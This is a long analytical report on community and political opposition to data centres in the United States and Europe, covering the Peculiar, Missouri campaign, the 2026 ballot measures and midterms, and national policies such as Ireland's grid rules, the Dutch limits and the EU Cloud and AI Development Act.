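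Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organise against, but by then a moratorium on new applications comes too late to stop that project. In Independence, Missouri, residents won a pause on new data centres, but the city exempted the Nebius AI site that had alarmed them, which it was already reviewing.

Residents may also be more inclined to fight projects that already look likely to be built. A developer with land, financing and an application draws protest, while a vague plan attracts little notice and is often dropped. Contested projects could then be built more often even if protest made construction less likely, so the table would not show that towns do better by keeping quiet.

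The data are also too rough to settle the matter. Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, but a city's ordinance applies only inside the city, so some projects in the "early restriction" group were never subject to one. Of the 18 projects in that group that had started, two began before the restriction, one began after it, and the other 15 have no known starting month. Where opposition is "not recorded", it may simply be missing from his four sources, which could easily happen in counties with few local news outlets.

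Residents want different things from a restriction, which also makes success harder to measure. Some want the site gone, some want time to study the plan, and some want better terms. A six-month pause fully satisfies those who want time but may do nothing for those who want the site gone.

### Peculiar, Missouri

Residents of Peculiar, a city some 20 miles south of Kansas City, got a proposed data center project stopped altogether. The city had about 4,600 inhabitants (Barakat, Cameron and colleagues, 2025, *Where Cloud Meets Cement*). A company approached its leaders in 2023, and Mayor Doug Stark announced the plan in January 2024 (Lewis, 2026, *Peculiar Data Center*). Diode Ventures, which builds technology sites for other firms, wanted to build a $1.5 billion project on 504 acres next to a new electricity substation. Its site plans showed up to seven buildings of 300,000 square feet each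 (Data Center Dynamics, *Peculiar officials in Missouri remove data centers from ordinance*).

Diode needed the city to allow data centres under its light industrial rules, and it needed the aldermen, the city's elected council members, to rezone the site from agricultural to industrial use. The aldermen took the first step by adding a definition of "data center" to the light industrial code. City officials signed a non-disclosure agreement and promised to waive all the project's property tax in return for agreed payments. One alderman, Robert Wells, later said that staff had compared data centres to computer equipment manufacturing and left out how much power and water data centres use.

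The second decision gave residents a chance to object. Data Center Dynamics' *Peculiar data center faces opposition in Missouri* reports that they initially asked for a wider buffer zone, hidden power poles and better protection from noise. One neighbour, Chad Buck, objected that the plans put a building of about 350,000 square feet about 50 feet from his area. The aldermen sent the rezoning back to the planning commission, which was due to consider it again in August.

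It is not clear whether the announcement or the rezoning set off the campaign. Lewis writes that residents organised almost immediately after January. But Ledonne reported in October, in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*, that they had been objecting for four months, which would put the start in early summer, around when the rezoning came up.

Diode's attempts to reassure people did not help much. Barakat and colleagues describe a meeting for close neighbours at which the firm set up separate stations instead of addressing the room, and people later found they had heard different answers to the same questions. Residents visited Meta and Google sites in Nebraska and Iowa, requested city records and secretly recorded officials. Their Facebook group, "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar", reached about 1,000 members. Reporters often described this as a sixth of the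 city's population, but some supporters came from neighbouring Raymore, and the mayor said many opponents lived outside the city.

Some of the claims that circulated were wrong or unproven. Barakat and colleagues mention outlandish rumours about the mayor and the city administrator. Campaigners estimated that the site would use 3.6 million to 6.75 million gallons of water a day, a very large amount for a small town. Some residents feared that the site's cameras would watch them. Diode Ventures replied in its *Harper Road Technology Park Updates* that security staff would be concerned only with the site and its data, and that the company would pay most of the cost of any improvements the wastewater system needed. By then many people no longer trusted the city to check such promises.

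In August Peculiar's aldermen unanimously adopted a 100-day moratorium on data centres, until 27 November, in front of a standing crowd of 60. *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers* (Bassett, 2024) reports a consensus that the city needed more research and perhaps new zoning rules. In October the planning commission tied 3–3 on whether to remove data centres from the light industrial code. The following Monday, 21 October, 13 residents spoke in favour of removal and nobody spoke against it. The aldermen then voted for it unanimously, so data centres were no longer a permitted use anywhere in the city. Alderman John Shatto apologised to the audience and said that people he trusted had misled the board (Bassett, *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*).

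Some features of Peculiar's case fit the research. The city had no data centre whose workers might have defended another, and residents made up for their inexperience by learning from places that had them. Few residents stood to gain directly. Barakat and colleagues also found that the town had been somewhat resistant to development in general. Lewis suggests that a largely white, middle-class community may have found it easier to win than a poorer one would, although Barakat and colleagues call Peculiar working-class.

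The timing fits less well, because the moratorium came in the seventh month after the announcement and Miklian found that most first restrictions came within six. The moratorium still stopped the project, because the aldermen had not yet rezoned the land and Diode had no active application that the city would have had to exempt. A developer's progress on permits seems a better guide to what a council can still do than the time since the announcement.

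The split among officials also mattered. The mayor supported the project to the end and called its opponents "boisterous and ill-informed", while the aldermen, who had the votes, blamed city staff. Blaming the staff let the aldermen change their minds without admitting they had been wrong about the site. If they had stood by the staff, residents would have needed a lawsuit or an election to overrule them.

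Stark resigned in 2025 while facing impeachment, and Shatto replaced him, Gamboa reported for a Kansas City television station. Opponents of the data centre had campaigned for Stark's removal, but the aldermen accused him of withholding financial information, so the data centre dispute may have had little to do with his resignation.

Peculiar is famous because its residents won, but a fair test of what made it different would have to include the three other campuses Diode was developing around Kansas City at the time, Hampton Meadows, Golden Plains and Rocky Branch Creek. The win has since encouraged resistance elsewhere. People from other states ask the Facebook group for advice, and Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns* (2026) describes other Midwestern communities following Peculiar's example. One of them is Festus, Missouri, where a resident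 who opposed a data centre in March 2026 said, much as Buck had in Peculiar, that she was not against growth.

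## How did data centres become an election issue in the United States?

In 2024, disputes like the one in Peculiar were still local. By the midterm elections for Congress and many state governorships on 3 November 2026, Senate candidates were running advertisements about data centres. A Democratic governor and a Republican governor had each paused approvals, and towns in ten states voted directly on data centres.

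### From zoning hearings to state capitals

Residents had been fighting individual sites for years. When a developer proposed a complex near Catlett, Virginia, in 2020, opponents formed a group, went door to door and eventually got the project cancelled. In early 2025 a woman in Coweta County, Georgia, read that a developer planned a data centre of more than 4.9 million square feet behind her house. She started a Facebook group that more than 8,000 people joined, according to *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026). The county board approved the project anyway, by three votes to two, and opponents began a legal fight.

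Disputes multiplied as companies built faster. Companies built more than 160 new AI data centres in three years, 70% more than in the three years before, according to a Bloomberg News analysis cited by Shah. Rising electricity bills also gave people who lived far from any site a reason to care. In Georgia, one of about ten states where voters elect utility regulators, Democrats unseated two Republican commissioners in November 2025 after a campaign largely about electricity bills. The next month Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, and legislation for one followed in March 2026.

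State legislators considered 267 bills on data centres in 2025 and introduced more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, according to a background paper by the North Dakota Legislature. Some of these bills dealt with tax incentives to attract the industry, so not all were hostile to it.

On 15 April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide data-centre moratorium, pending further study, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it a few days later. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large new sites on 4 June. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, issued an executive order that paused certain state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more, while regulators wrote new standards. The order covers only some permits and only large sites, though it has been widely described as the country's first statewide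 moratorium.

Texas followed on 10 August, when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused approvals of new data centres until the state had audited connections to its electricity grid. In July his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Abbott may have planned the audit before then, but his pause meant that both candidates for governor of a leading data centre state favoured at least a temporary halt.

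### Many places to object

Data centres became an election issue partly because American government gives opponents so many places to object. A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs an elected council to rezone it after a public hearing. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had no zoning, and therefore no say over a data centre planned at an old power plant, until its voters adopted zoning in November.

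In many places residents can also overrule the council. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four to a vote. Costello and Nissley (2026) report in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* that a residents' group in Trenton, Ohio, gathered signatures for a city charter amendment banning data centres above 25 MW. Montminy (2026) adds in *Data Centers on the Ballot* that some disputes led to recall elections, in which voters can remove an official mid-term.

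Opponents of data centres who lose at one level of government can still try another. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes communities turning to local ballots after Mills's veto. The veto cannot have started the trend, because voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a measure earlier that April requiring their consent to tax incentives. But opponents in Maine could still turn to their town governments after the veto, and several towns adopted their own moratoriums in November.

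Getting a measure onto a statewide ballot has proved much harder. In Ohio, backers of a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 MW fell short of the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July and are now aiming for November 2027. Massachusetts campaigners have filed an initiative that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data centre, but it could not reach the ballot before November 2028.

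Kitschelt found that American opponents of nuclear power used official procedures in much the same way. Such procedures were of little use against GM crops, which seldom needed a local decision. A large data centre nearly always needs one, made by officials whom local people can vote out.

### Opposition in both parties

In March 2026, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Other polls that year gave similar figures, but they used different questions and samples, so they do not show whether opposition was growing. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) compares two Pew surveys that asked the same questions, one in January and one of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August.

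| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for… | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| The lives of people nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| The locality's tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 |

The share who thought data centres made life worse for neighbours rose the most, by 19 points. Relatively few thought they were bad for jobs or tax revenue, the two benefits developers usually advertise, so Americans could evidently dislike the sites without rejecting the economic case for them.

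Opposition to data centres also rises as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports these figures along with much of the other polling.

Majorities in both parties oppose data centres in their communities. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who voted in November, the figures were 87%, 78% and 62%, according to CBS News.

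One reason for the agreement is that the complaints are not tied to either party. When pollsters at TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. In the Massachusetts survey, which let people answer in their own words, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. The top worry differs between the two surveys, but a conservative farmer and a suburban environmentalist could each find a reason for opposition in either list.

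A campaigner in El Paso, Texas, told Ruddock that people in rural counties in particular resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. That complaint combines a conservative dislike of subsidies with a more left-wing dislike of large companies.

The parties' leaders have been less united than their voters. President Donald Trump strongly supports data centres, but many of the local officials who opposed them are Republicans. In Kolb's comparison of nuclear programmes, conflict among politicians was the factor most closely associated with cancelled reactors. On data centres, Republicans disagree with one another as well as with Democrats, so a Republican council member can oppose a site without seeming to side with Democrats.

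### The votes of 3 November

Published totals for the November ballot questions differ. Ballotpedia, which catalogues American elections, counted 41 local measures, of which opponents of data centres won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Lundry, a pollster who built a tracker for the votes, counted 47, of which opponents won 46. Much of the gap comes from Maine, where Lundry counted seven town moratoriums and Ballotpedia three. Miklian counted 42, all decided against developers, but the other two counts include one vote that opponents lost, in Harwood, North Dakota.

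Opponents won most of the votes by wide margins. Their median share was about 77%, and they took 73% of the roughly 260,000 ballots cast. Their narrowest win was in Sprigg Township, where 53% of 627 voters adopted zoning. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters chose the restrictive side.

| What voters were deciding | Measures | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
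| Conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory questions | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit, mostly 25 MW | 14 | 71% |
| General rules that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture, and that votes on procedure are much closer. The last row supports this, although its average would be 57% without Harwood. The differences between the other rows mean less, because different towns voted on each type of question. Advisory questions are also non-binding, so an angry vote on one has no legal effect.

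Confusing ballot wording cannot explain the results. People who are unsure about a ballot question often vote No, which would help data centre opponents when a Yes vote means allowing a project. Opponents won all 13 votes of that kind, but they also won nearly all the votes where Yes meant a restriction.

Places with very different politics voted the same way. In Alhambra, a strongly Democratic city outside Los Angeles, a partial count showed 83% in favour of locking in the city's ban. Morgan County usually votes Republican by a wide margin, as do the Ohio counties that include Sprigg Township and Wilmington. In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn the rezonings.

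The towns that voted are not typical of the country, though. In September Ballotpedia found that citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, and local governing bodies had put the other seven there. Most of the votes therefore took place where opponents were already organised. They are good evidence that organised opponents can win a majority in their town, but weaker evidence about towns where nobody collected signatures.

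Harwood, North Dakota, is a weak counterexample. About 76% of its 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large projects. The measure did not mention data centres, and it would not have affected the Applied Digital site that the council had made way for in September 2025. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, Blake Hankey, who campaigned against the measure, said the vote was not a simple one on data centres.

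On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on two ordinances that residents had forced onto the ballot. The ordinances let the city issue bonds for a data centre owned by Serverfarm, lease the project to its developers and accept agreed payments in place of taxes. Voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds, Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Serverfarm was already building, and McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the measures decided the financing, not whether the site would exist. By then a No vote might have cost the city the payments without removing the building.

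Opponents of data centres have won 46 of the 49 local measures decided in 2026, counting Clarksville and using Ballotpedia's definition. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a ban aimed at a site that still needs the city's approval.

### How much it mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates who had campaigned against data centres did well. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after advertisements called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott, and James Talarico, who wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, won a Senate seat. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers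 in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many of them.

But Democrats also took governorships in Iowa and Nevada and Senate seats in states such as Kansas and South Carolina. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, sees the local revolts as an early sign of the result, but also cites high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. Any of these could have produced large Democratic gains without disputes over data centres.

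How much voters say data centres influenced their vote depends heavily on the question. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with about 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centres crucial. When TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centres, placing them 14th of 15.

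OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, and it needs data centres, so it would welcome a finding that they barely mattered to voters. But the survey's most useful result comes from an experiment, which does not depend on who paid. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. Many people in the first half would have given some weight to almost any issue they were asked about, so NBC's 56% is probably too high as well.

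Survey researchers writing for TPM argue that the backlash helped Democrats win because voters associated Republicans with an unpopular industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so this would be true even if the issue had changed no votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local site, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

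Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of the problem people could vote against. This seems the best reading of the polls, though data centres could still have affected a close race such as Ohio's. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the swing in places with proposed sites to the swing in similar places without them.

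Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into wins. Whether or not opposition to data centres had won votes, Goldman Sachs expected the winners to act on it. According to Hashim, the bank told investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States.

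### Who wants the sites, and who can overrule a ban

Local officials who support data centres mostly point to tax revenue. In October 2025 the supervisors of Powhatan County, Virginia, unanimously approved a $3 billion project because they expected it to reduce the county's dependence on taxes on homes. Their planning commission had unanimously advised them to reject it. Coweta County's administrator gave Shah a similar defence of the three board members who had voted for the site there.

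Building trades unions have generally supported data centres as well, since a large site can employ their members for a year or more. Neighbours have a different interest because they will live beside the site after construction ends.

Even some business groups acknowledge the frustration over data centres. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quotes Lindsey Short, who handles energy policy for the association. She opposed shutting out investment through a statewide ban, but said that such frustration "does not come out of nowhere". Manufacturers also buy electricity and may pay more for it if data centres drive up demand.

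Some states have instead tried to take the decision away from local governments. In April 2025, before most of the local bans existed, West Virginia passed House Bill 2014, which prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to data centres that the state has certified. The law also leaves the host county with less than half of the property tax those data centres pay. Miklian describes such preemption as a common response by states to local policies they dislike. The North Dakota Legislature lists local authority over land among the main subjects of recent data centre bills.

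State power can also work against developers. The pauses in New York and Texas apply even to towns that want a data centre. A state that takes control of siting to speed up construction therefore gives the next governor the means to stop it.

Preemption also carries a political risk that did not exist when West Virginia acted, because legislators who override local bans would now be opposing large majorities, often including their own party's voters. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves.

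## Why do European countries differ over data centres?

European countries share much of the law that applies to data centres, including EU directives on environmental assessment and water. The United Kingdom kept most of these rules when it left the EU, and Norway applies many of them through its trade agreement with the EU. But planning systems, power grids and party politics are still national, and outcomes differ between countries as much as they did for GM crops.

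### Ireland's grid

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. The CSO, the state statistics office, puts their share at 23% for 2025, compared with 28% for all homes. Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in national consumption from 2015 to 2025, since all other customers together used only 8% more.

Most of this load falls on the Dublin area. Ireland has more than 80 data centres, mainly in and around the city, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23 percent of Ireland's electricity supply in 2025*. By 2021 EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, was worried about both the country's electricity supply and the capacity of the lines around Dublin.

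That June the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), decided against a moratorium. It proposed that grid operators favour applicants who were outside congested areas, could generate as much power as they drew, and would cut their use on request. In November it told the operators to offer a connection only if these criteria showed that it suited the needs of the electricity system. The Dublin law firm William Fry called the effect a de facto moratorium in its note *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. Data centres' electricity use still rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, largely because companies kept increasing their use of connections they already had.

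The CRU replaced those rules in December 2025. A developer who wants a data centre connection of more than 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly the same number of megawatts) must now add enough generation or storage, on or near the site, to match the most power the site may draw. That plant must sell into the wholesale market, so it also helps the rest of the grid. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA can meet the requirement with their own plant on simpler terms. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt, but a developer may not split a project to get under the limit. If the backup proves unreliable, the grid operator can reduce the capacity of the site's connection.

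New data centres must also match at least 80% of their yearly electricity use with additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland within six years of starting up. Generators that can run on demand often burn gas, so the rule that protects the grid may strengthen the climate objection to data centres. Grid operators must now judge each application at its exact location rather than treating broad regions alike. The law firm William Fry says the decision could "reignite the sector".

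Much of the future growth doesn't depend on these rules. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that data centres will use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034, based on connections already under contract. If that is right, the share would rise well above today's even with a ban on new sites. But in the same forecast, EirGrid expected data centres to use 9.4 TWh in 2025, and the CSO measured 7.7 TWh. The two figures may cover different sites, since the CSO identifies data centres partly by searching for company names, but the gap is a reason to treat the 31% with caution.

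### Irish objectors, councils and parties

Irish planning law gives individuals a lot of power to delay a project. A council decides first, but anyone who has commented on an application can normally appeal to a national planning board, and the courts can then review the board's decision.

Apple planned an €850 million data centre at Athenry, a small town in County Galway. Thousands of local people marched in favour of it and the planning board approved it, but a few objectors stopped it through repeated appeals. Apple withdrew on 10 May 2018 after three years of delays, two weeks after the Supreme Court let the main objectors continue their challenge (Brodie 2020, *Stuck in Mud in the Fields of Athenry*).

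Councils have less freedom than individual objectors to oppose data centres. In 2022 South Dublin's councillors voted to ban new data centres in the county's development plan, and the government ordered them to reverse the ban. The council could still refuse individual applications, and two years later it refused Google an extension at Grange Castle, citing insufficient grid capacity and a lack of renewable power on site.

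Ireland's national parties have divided roughly along government and opposition lines. In June 2026 Labour proposed a moratorium on data centres and a levy to recover the costs they add to household bills. The energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected the motion and compared data centres to Germany's car industry (Matthews, 2026, *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*). In November the small left-wing party People Before Profit announced a bill to prohibit planning permission for data centres until Ireland meets its national climate objective, a climate-neutral economy by 2050. The ban could therefore last more than twenty years. The government defeated a similar bill from the party five years earlier.

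Local politicians don't always follow the national line. *PBP pledge ban on "energy vampire" data centres* (Finnerty, 2026) quotes a campaigner in Drogheda, north of Dublin, on a proposed 36 MW data centre beside the River Boyne. She said that councillors from Labour and Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, had praised the project because it promised local regeneration. She also said that opposition grew during 2026 as people learned more.

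*Canary in the data mine* (Murphy and Brodie, 2026) traces Irish activism against data centres to the mid-2010s. Murphy and Brodie argue that campaigners have grown more antagonistic while the state has kept helping the industry, and that the two remain "out of step". They also doubt that campaigners gain much by just publicising environmental damage. The industry already presents itself as part of a combined green and digital transition, and can answer figures on electricity use with promises of wind farms. Murphy and Brodie describe their approach as scholar-activist, so their call for a more openly antagonistic stance is partly advice to a movement they support.

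On 7 November 2026, around 2,000 people joined Ireland's first national march against data centres, in Dublin. *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (Conlon, 2026) describes community groups from all over the country marching with politicians and Friends of the Earth. According to The Irish Times' *They are tearing communities apart* (2026), many complained of energy bills and a lack of transparency. The regulator had imposed Ireland's strictest limit on the industry five years earlier, before any protest on this scale, because it feared power shortages.

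### How Zeewolde stopped Meta

Data centres used only 3.3% of Dutch electricity in 2021, but they cluster around Amsterdam, where the internet exchange is. In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new ones for a year because the sites were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. The pause pushed developers of the largest sites further towards the countryside.

Meta planned a data centre in Zeewolde, a municipality of about 23,000 people on land reclaimed from the sea. For much of the process, the applicant appeared as Polder Networks. The project would have covered 166 hectares of farmland and used about 1.38 TWh of electricity a year, more than a third of what all Dutch data centres used in 2021. It was code-named Operation Tulip, and residents organised against it on Meta's own platform, as Barakat and colleagues note.

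On 16 December 2021 the municipal council voted 11 to 8 to rezone the land. The day before, four parties had published their agreement to form a national government. In it they said that hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that technology companies run, used too much renewable energy for the value they brought, and they promised tighter national control.

In February 2022, the new planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, barred municipalities for nine months from approving new data centres larger than 10 hectares with a connection of 70 MW or more. The ban did not cover Meta's project in Zeewolde because the council had already voted, but the state owned part of the land, and Meta could not build without buying it.

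Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that had opposed the data centre, came first in the local elections on 16 March. The Senate then asked the government to prevent any irreversible step. Meta paused the project on 29 March and withdrew in July.

Opponents lost the formal vote on the site but still won within a few months. They needed a national government that was already changing its mind, public ownership of some of the land, and an election three months after the council's decision. Kolb's point about nuclear power also applies, since Meta had not started building and the Dutch government could abandon the project with little loss.

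The national halt became a permanent rule with the same size limits. Municipalities can no longer approve data centres that large, except in two places that already had them, Eemshaven on the northern coast and Hollands Kroon in the province of North Holland.

Residents of Hollands Kroon also had complaints about the data centres that Microsoft and Google had built near the village of Middenmeer. They had put up with a large wind farm, then learned that Microsoft had bought its electricity. In 2022 a regional newspaper revealed that Microsoft's site had used 84 million litres of water the year before, several times what the municipality had been told to expect. *The Shape of the Cloud* (2023), by the political scientist Julia Rone, treats the disputes in North Holland as arguments about democratic control as well as about energy and land. The national rule protects the countryside elsewhere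 by keeping the largest sites in places that already had them, but it left the question of democratic control open in Hollands Kroon.

### France and Germany

France has surplus electricity. Its net exports reached a record 89 TWh in 2024, and data centres use only about 2% of its power. The government has advertised this surplus to foreign investors, and one consortium plans a campus of up to 1.4 GW at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

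Even so, data centres face local opposition in Marseille, a landing point for undersea cables where operators have built a cluster of them in and around the port. A collective called Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was beneath our feet") campaigns against them. Opponents argue that the sites take power the city needs for electric buses and docked ships. Sébastien Barles, a Green deputy mayor, called for a moratorium.

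French mayors normally issue building permits, which gives towns some power to refuse projects. A 2023 law lets the national government declare an industrial project to be of major national interest, after which the state issues the permit and can rewrite the local plan. In June 2025 the National Assembly voted to extend this to the largest data centres. Centrist and right-wing parties mostly supported the extension, while the Greens and the left-wing La France insoumise opposed it. France's approach resembles what Kitschelt described for nuclear power, a state closed to opponents but able to carry out its policies. Opponents of data centres have allies in parliament, but not enough to win, and the faster procedure gives them fewer chances to delay projects.

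German data centres used about 4% of the country's electricity in 2024. The largest concentration is in Frankfurt, which has one of the world's busiest internet exchanges. The city restricted new sites to designated zones in 2022 because data centres were outbidding other firms for land. It needed nobody's permission, since German municipalities write their own binding land-use plans. A national law of 2023 requires operators to reuse part of the waste heat from new data centres. The Social Democrats and Greens, who governed both the city and the country with other parties, chose to regulate data centres rather than stop them.

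Street protest in Germany came later and was small. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) describes what its organisers called Berlin's first protest against data centres and AI, on 6 November 2026. A small group stood outside two campuses in Mariendorf that will have more than 100 MW of power for computers when complete. The operator had cancelled an open day there, citing security. One passer-by had not known the site had a data centre, which is some evidence that people in a large city can live near one without forming an opinion about it.

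The protesters' spokesperson, Caro Weber, objected that nobody outside could tell whether the computers were producing disinformation or running weapons. Such complaints about AI itself were rare in Drogheda and Zeewolde. They may be easier to make where the buildings are already built and there is no permit left to fight.

### Water in Spain and the courts in Britain

In Spain the main complaint is about water. Amazon runs data centres in Aragon, in the dry north-east, and in 2024 asked the regional government for permission to use 48% more water at them. Meta plans a site at Talavera de la Reina, in central Spain, that would need more than 500 million litres of water a year. Campaigners founded a group called Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, "your cloud dries my river", and protesters elsewhere have since used the slogan.

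Spain's regional governments decide on data centre projects and can declare them of general interest, which speeds up permits and overrides some municipal rules. The conservative People's Party governs Aragon and the Socialists govern Castilla-La Mancha, which includes Talavera, and both parties have courted the industry. Opponents therefore rely on environmental groups and small left-wing parties, and have been more successful at publicising water use than at blocking sites. Regions also compete for investment, so a regional leader who refuses a data centre may expect a neighbouring region to get it.

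British data centres use around 2.5% of national electricity, but the grid in west London is under heavy strain. In 2022 developers learned that some new housing there might wait years for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken the capacity. Amsterdam had responded to similar growth by pausing new data centres, but the British government classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In January 2025 Labour ministers announced AI growth zones, where they promise quicker planning decisions and access to power.

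A council normally decides first, but ministers can take over an application or overturn a refusal on appeal. At Iver, west of London, Buckinghamshire's Conservative-led council refused a 90 MW data centre on a former landfill site, and Labour's Angela Rayner approved it in July 2025. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan took the government to court. In January 2026 ministers accepted that the decision was legally flawed and that the court should quash it.

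Labour has pushed for the sites while councils of several parties have resisted them, so the conflict is more between Westminster and local government than between left and right. Opponents have gone to court, as Irish opponents did at Athenry. If a court quashes a permission, the project can survive because the minister can take the decision again with better reasons.

### Norway

Norway produced a record 157 TWh of electricity in 2024, nearly all from hydropower, and used much less. Data centres use a small share of the country's electricity. Google is building one at Skien, in the south, and TikTok rents a large site near Hamar. Municipalities control land use, so a hostile council could normally refuse a site, but many have welcomed data centres for the jobs and tax revenue.

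In Norway's best-known dispute, Nammo, an ammunition manufacturer that wanted to produce more shells for Ukraine, complained in 2023 that TikTok's data centre had taken the spare electricity in its area. A country with ample power can still have local shortages because its power lines have limited capacity. In 2025 the Labour government proposed a temporary ban on new data centres that mine cryptocurrency, which it considered a poor use of power, but not on data centres in general. Opponents of data centres have won little, though few have organised.

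### An EU plan and a common opponent

Until 2026 most European data centre campaigns had separate targets. On 3 June the European Commission gave them a common one by proposing the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Its explanatory memorandum argues that Europe depends too much on foreign firms. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the EU's cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

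Member states would have to name at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect, preferably on previously developed land, according to Euronews (2026). Authorities would have 12 months to decide whether to approve a data centre in a zone. The law firm Schjødt notes that this period starts only when the developer has filed a complete application, and that it does not cover permits for particular installations. Projects in the zones would also qualify for faster environmental assessment.

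The industry association EUDCA supports the zones because it sees slow permits as a main barrier to building. Opponents agree that permits slow construction, but they see the delay as a safeguard and fear losing their chance to intervene. Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher at the Berlin protest, told Turki that planning is the bottleneck for data centres and also the point where communities "can engage and make a difference".

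Legal scholars are also worried about the pace of expansion and the limited attention to its social impact, according to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). But in Brussels the argument has mostly been about trade. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, attributes the objections mainly to non-EU interests that consider the proposal discriminatory.

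Ireland has the heaviest data centre load in the EU, and the Act would add more. Ireland also chairs the Council of the EU until the end of 2026, so it drafts the governments' common position on the Act. An opinion piece, *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026), accuses Ireland of making it easier for American firms to qualify as "sovereign" providers.

Opponents held their first Europe-wide protests on 6 and 7 November, in cities including London, Amsterdam, Paris, Vienna, Helsinki and Zaragoza. Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of around 100 groups from 15 countries, coordinated the protests and demanded a moratorium on new large sites. The Irish Times' *All the benefit is for Big Tech* (2026) counted almost 100 protests in 16 countries. As with the American protests in July, the total partly reflects the organisers' reach. Attendance ranged from about 2,000 in Dublin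 to a small group in Berlin.

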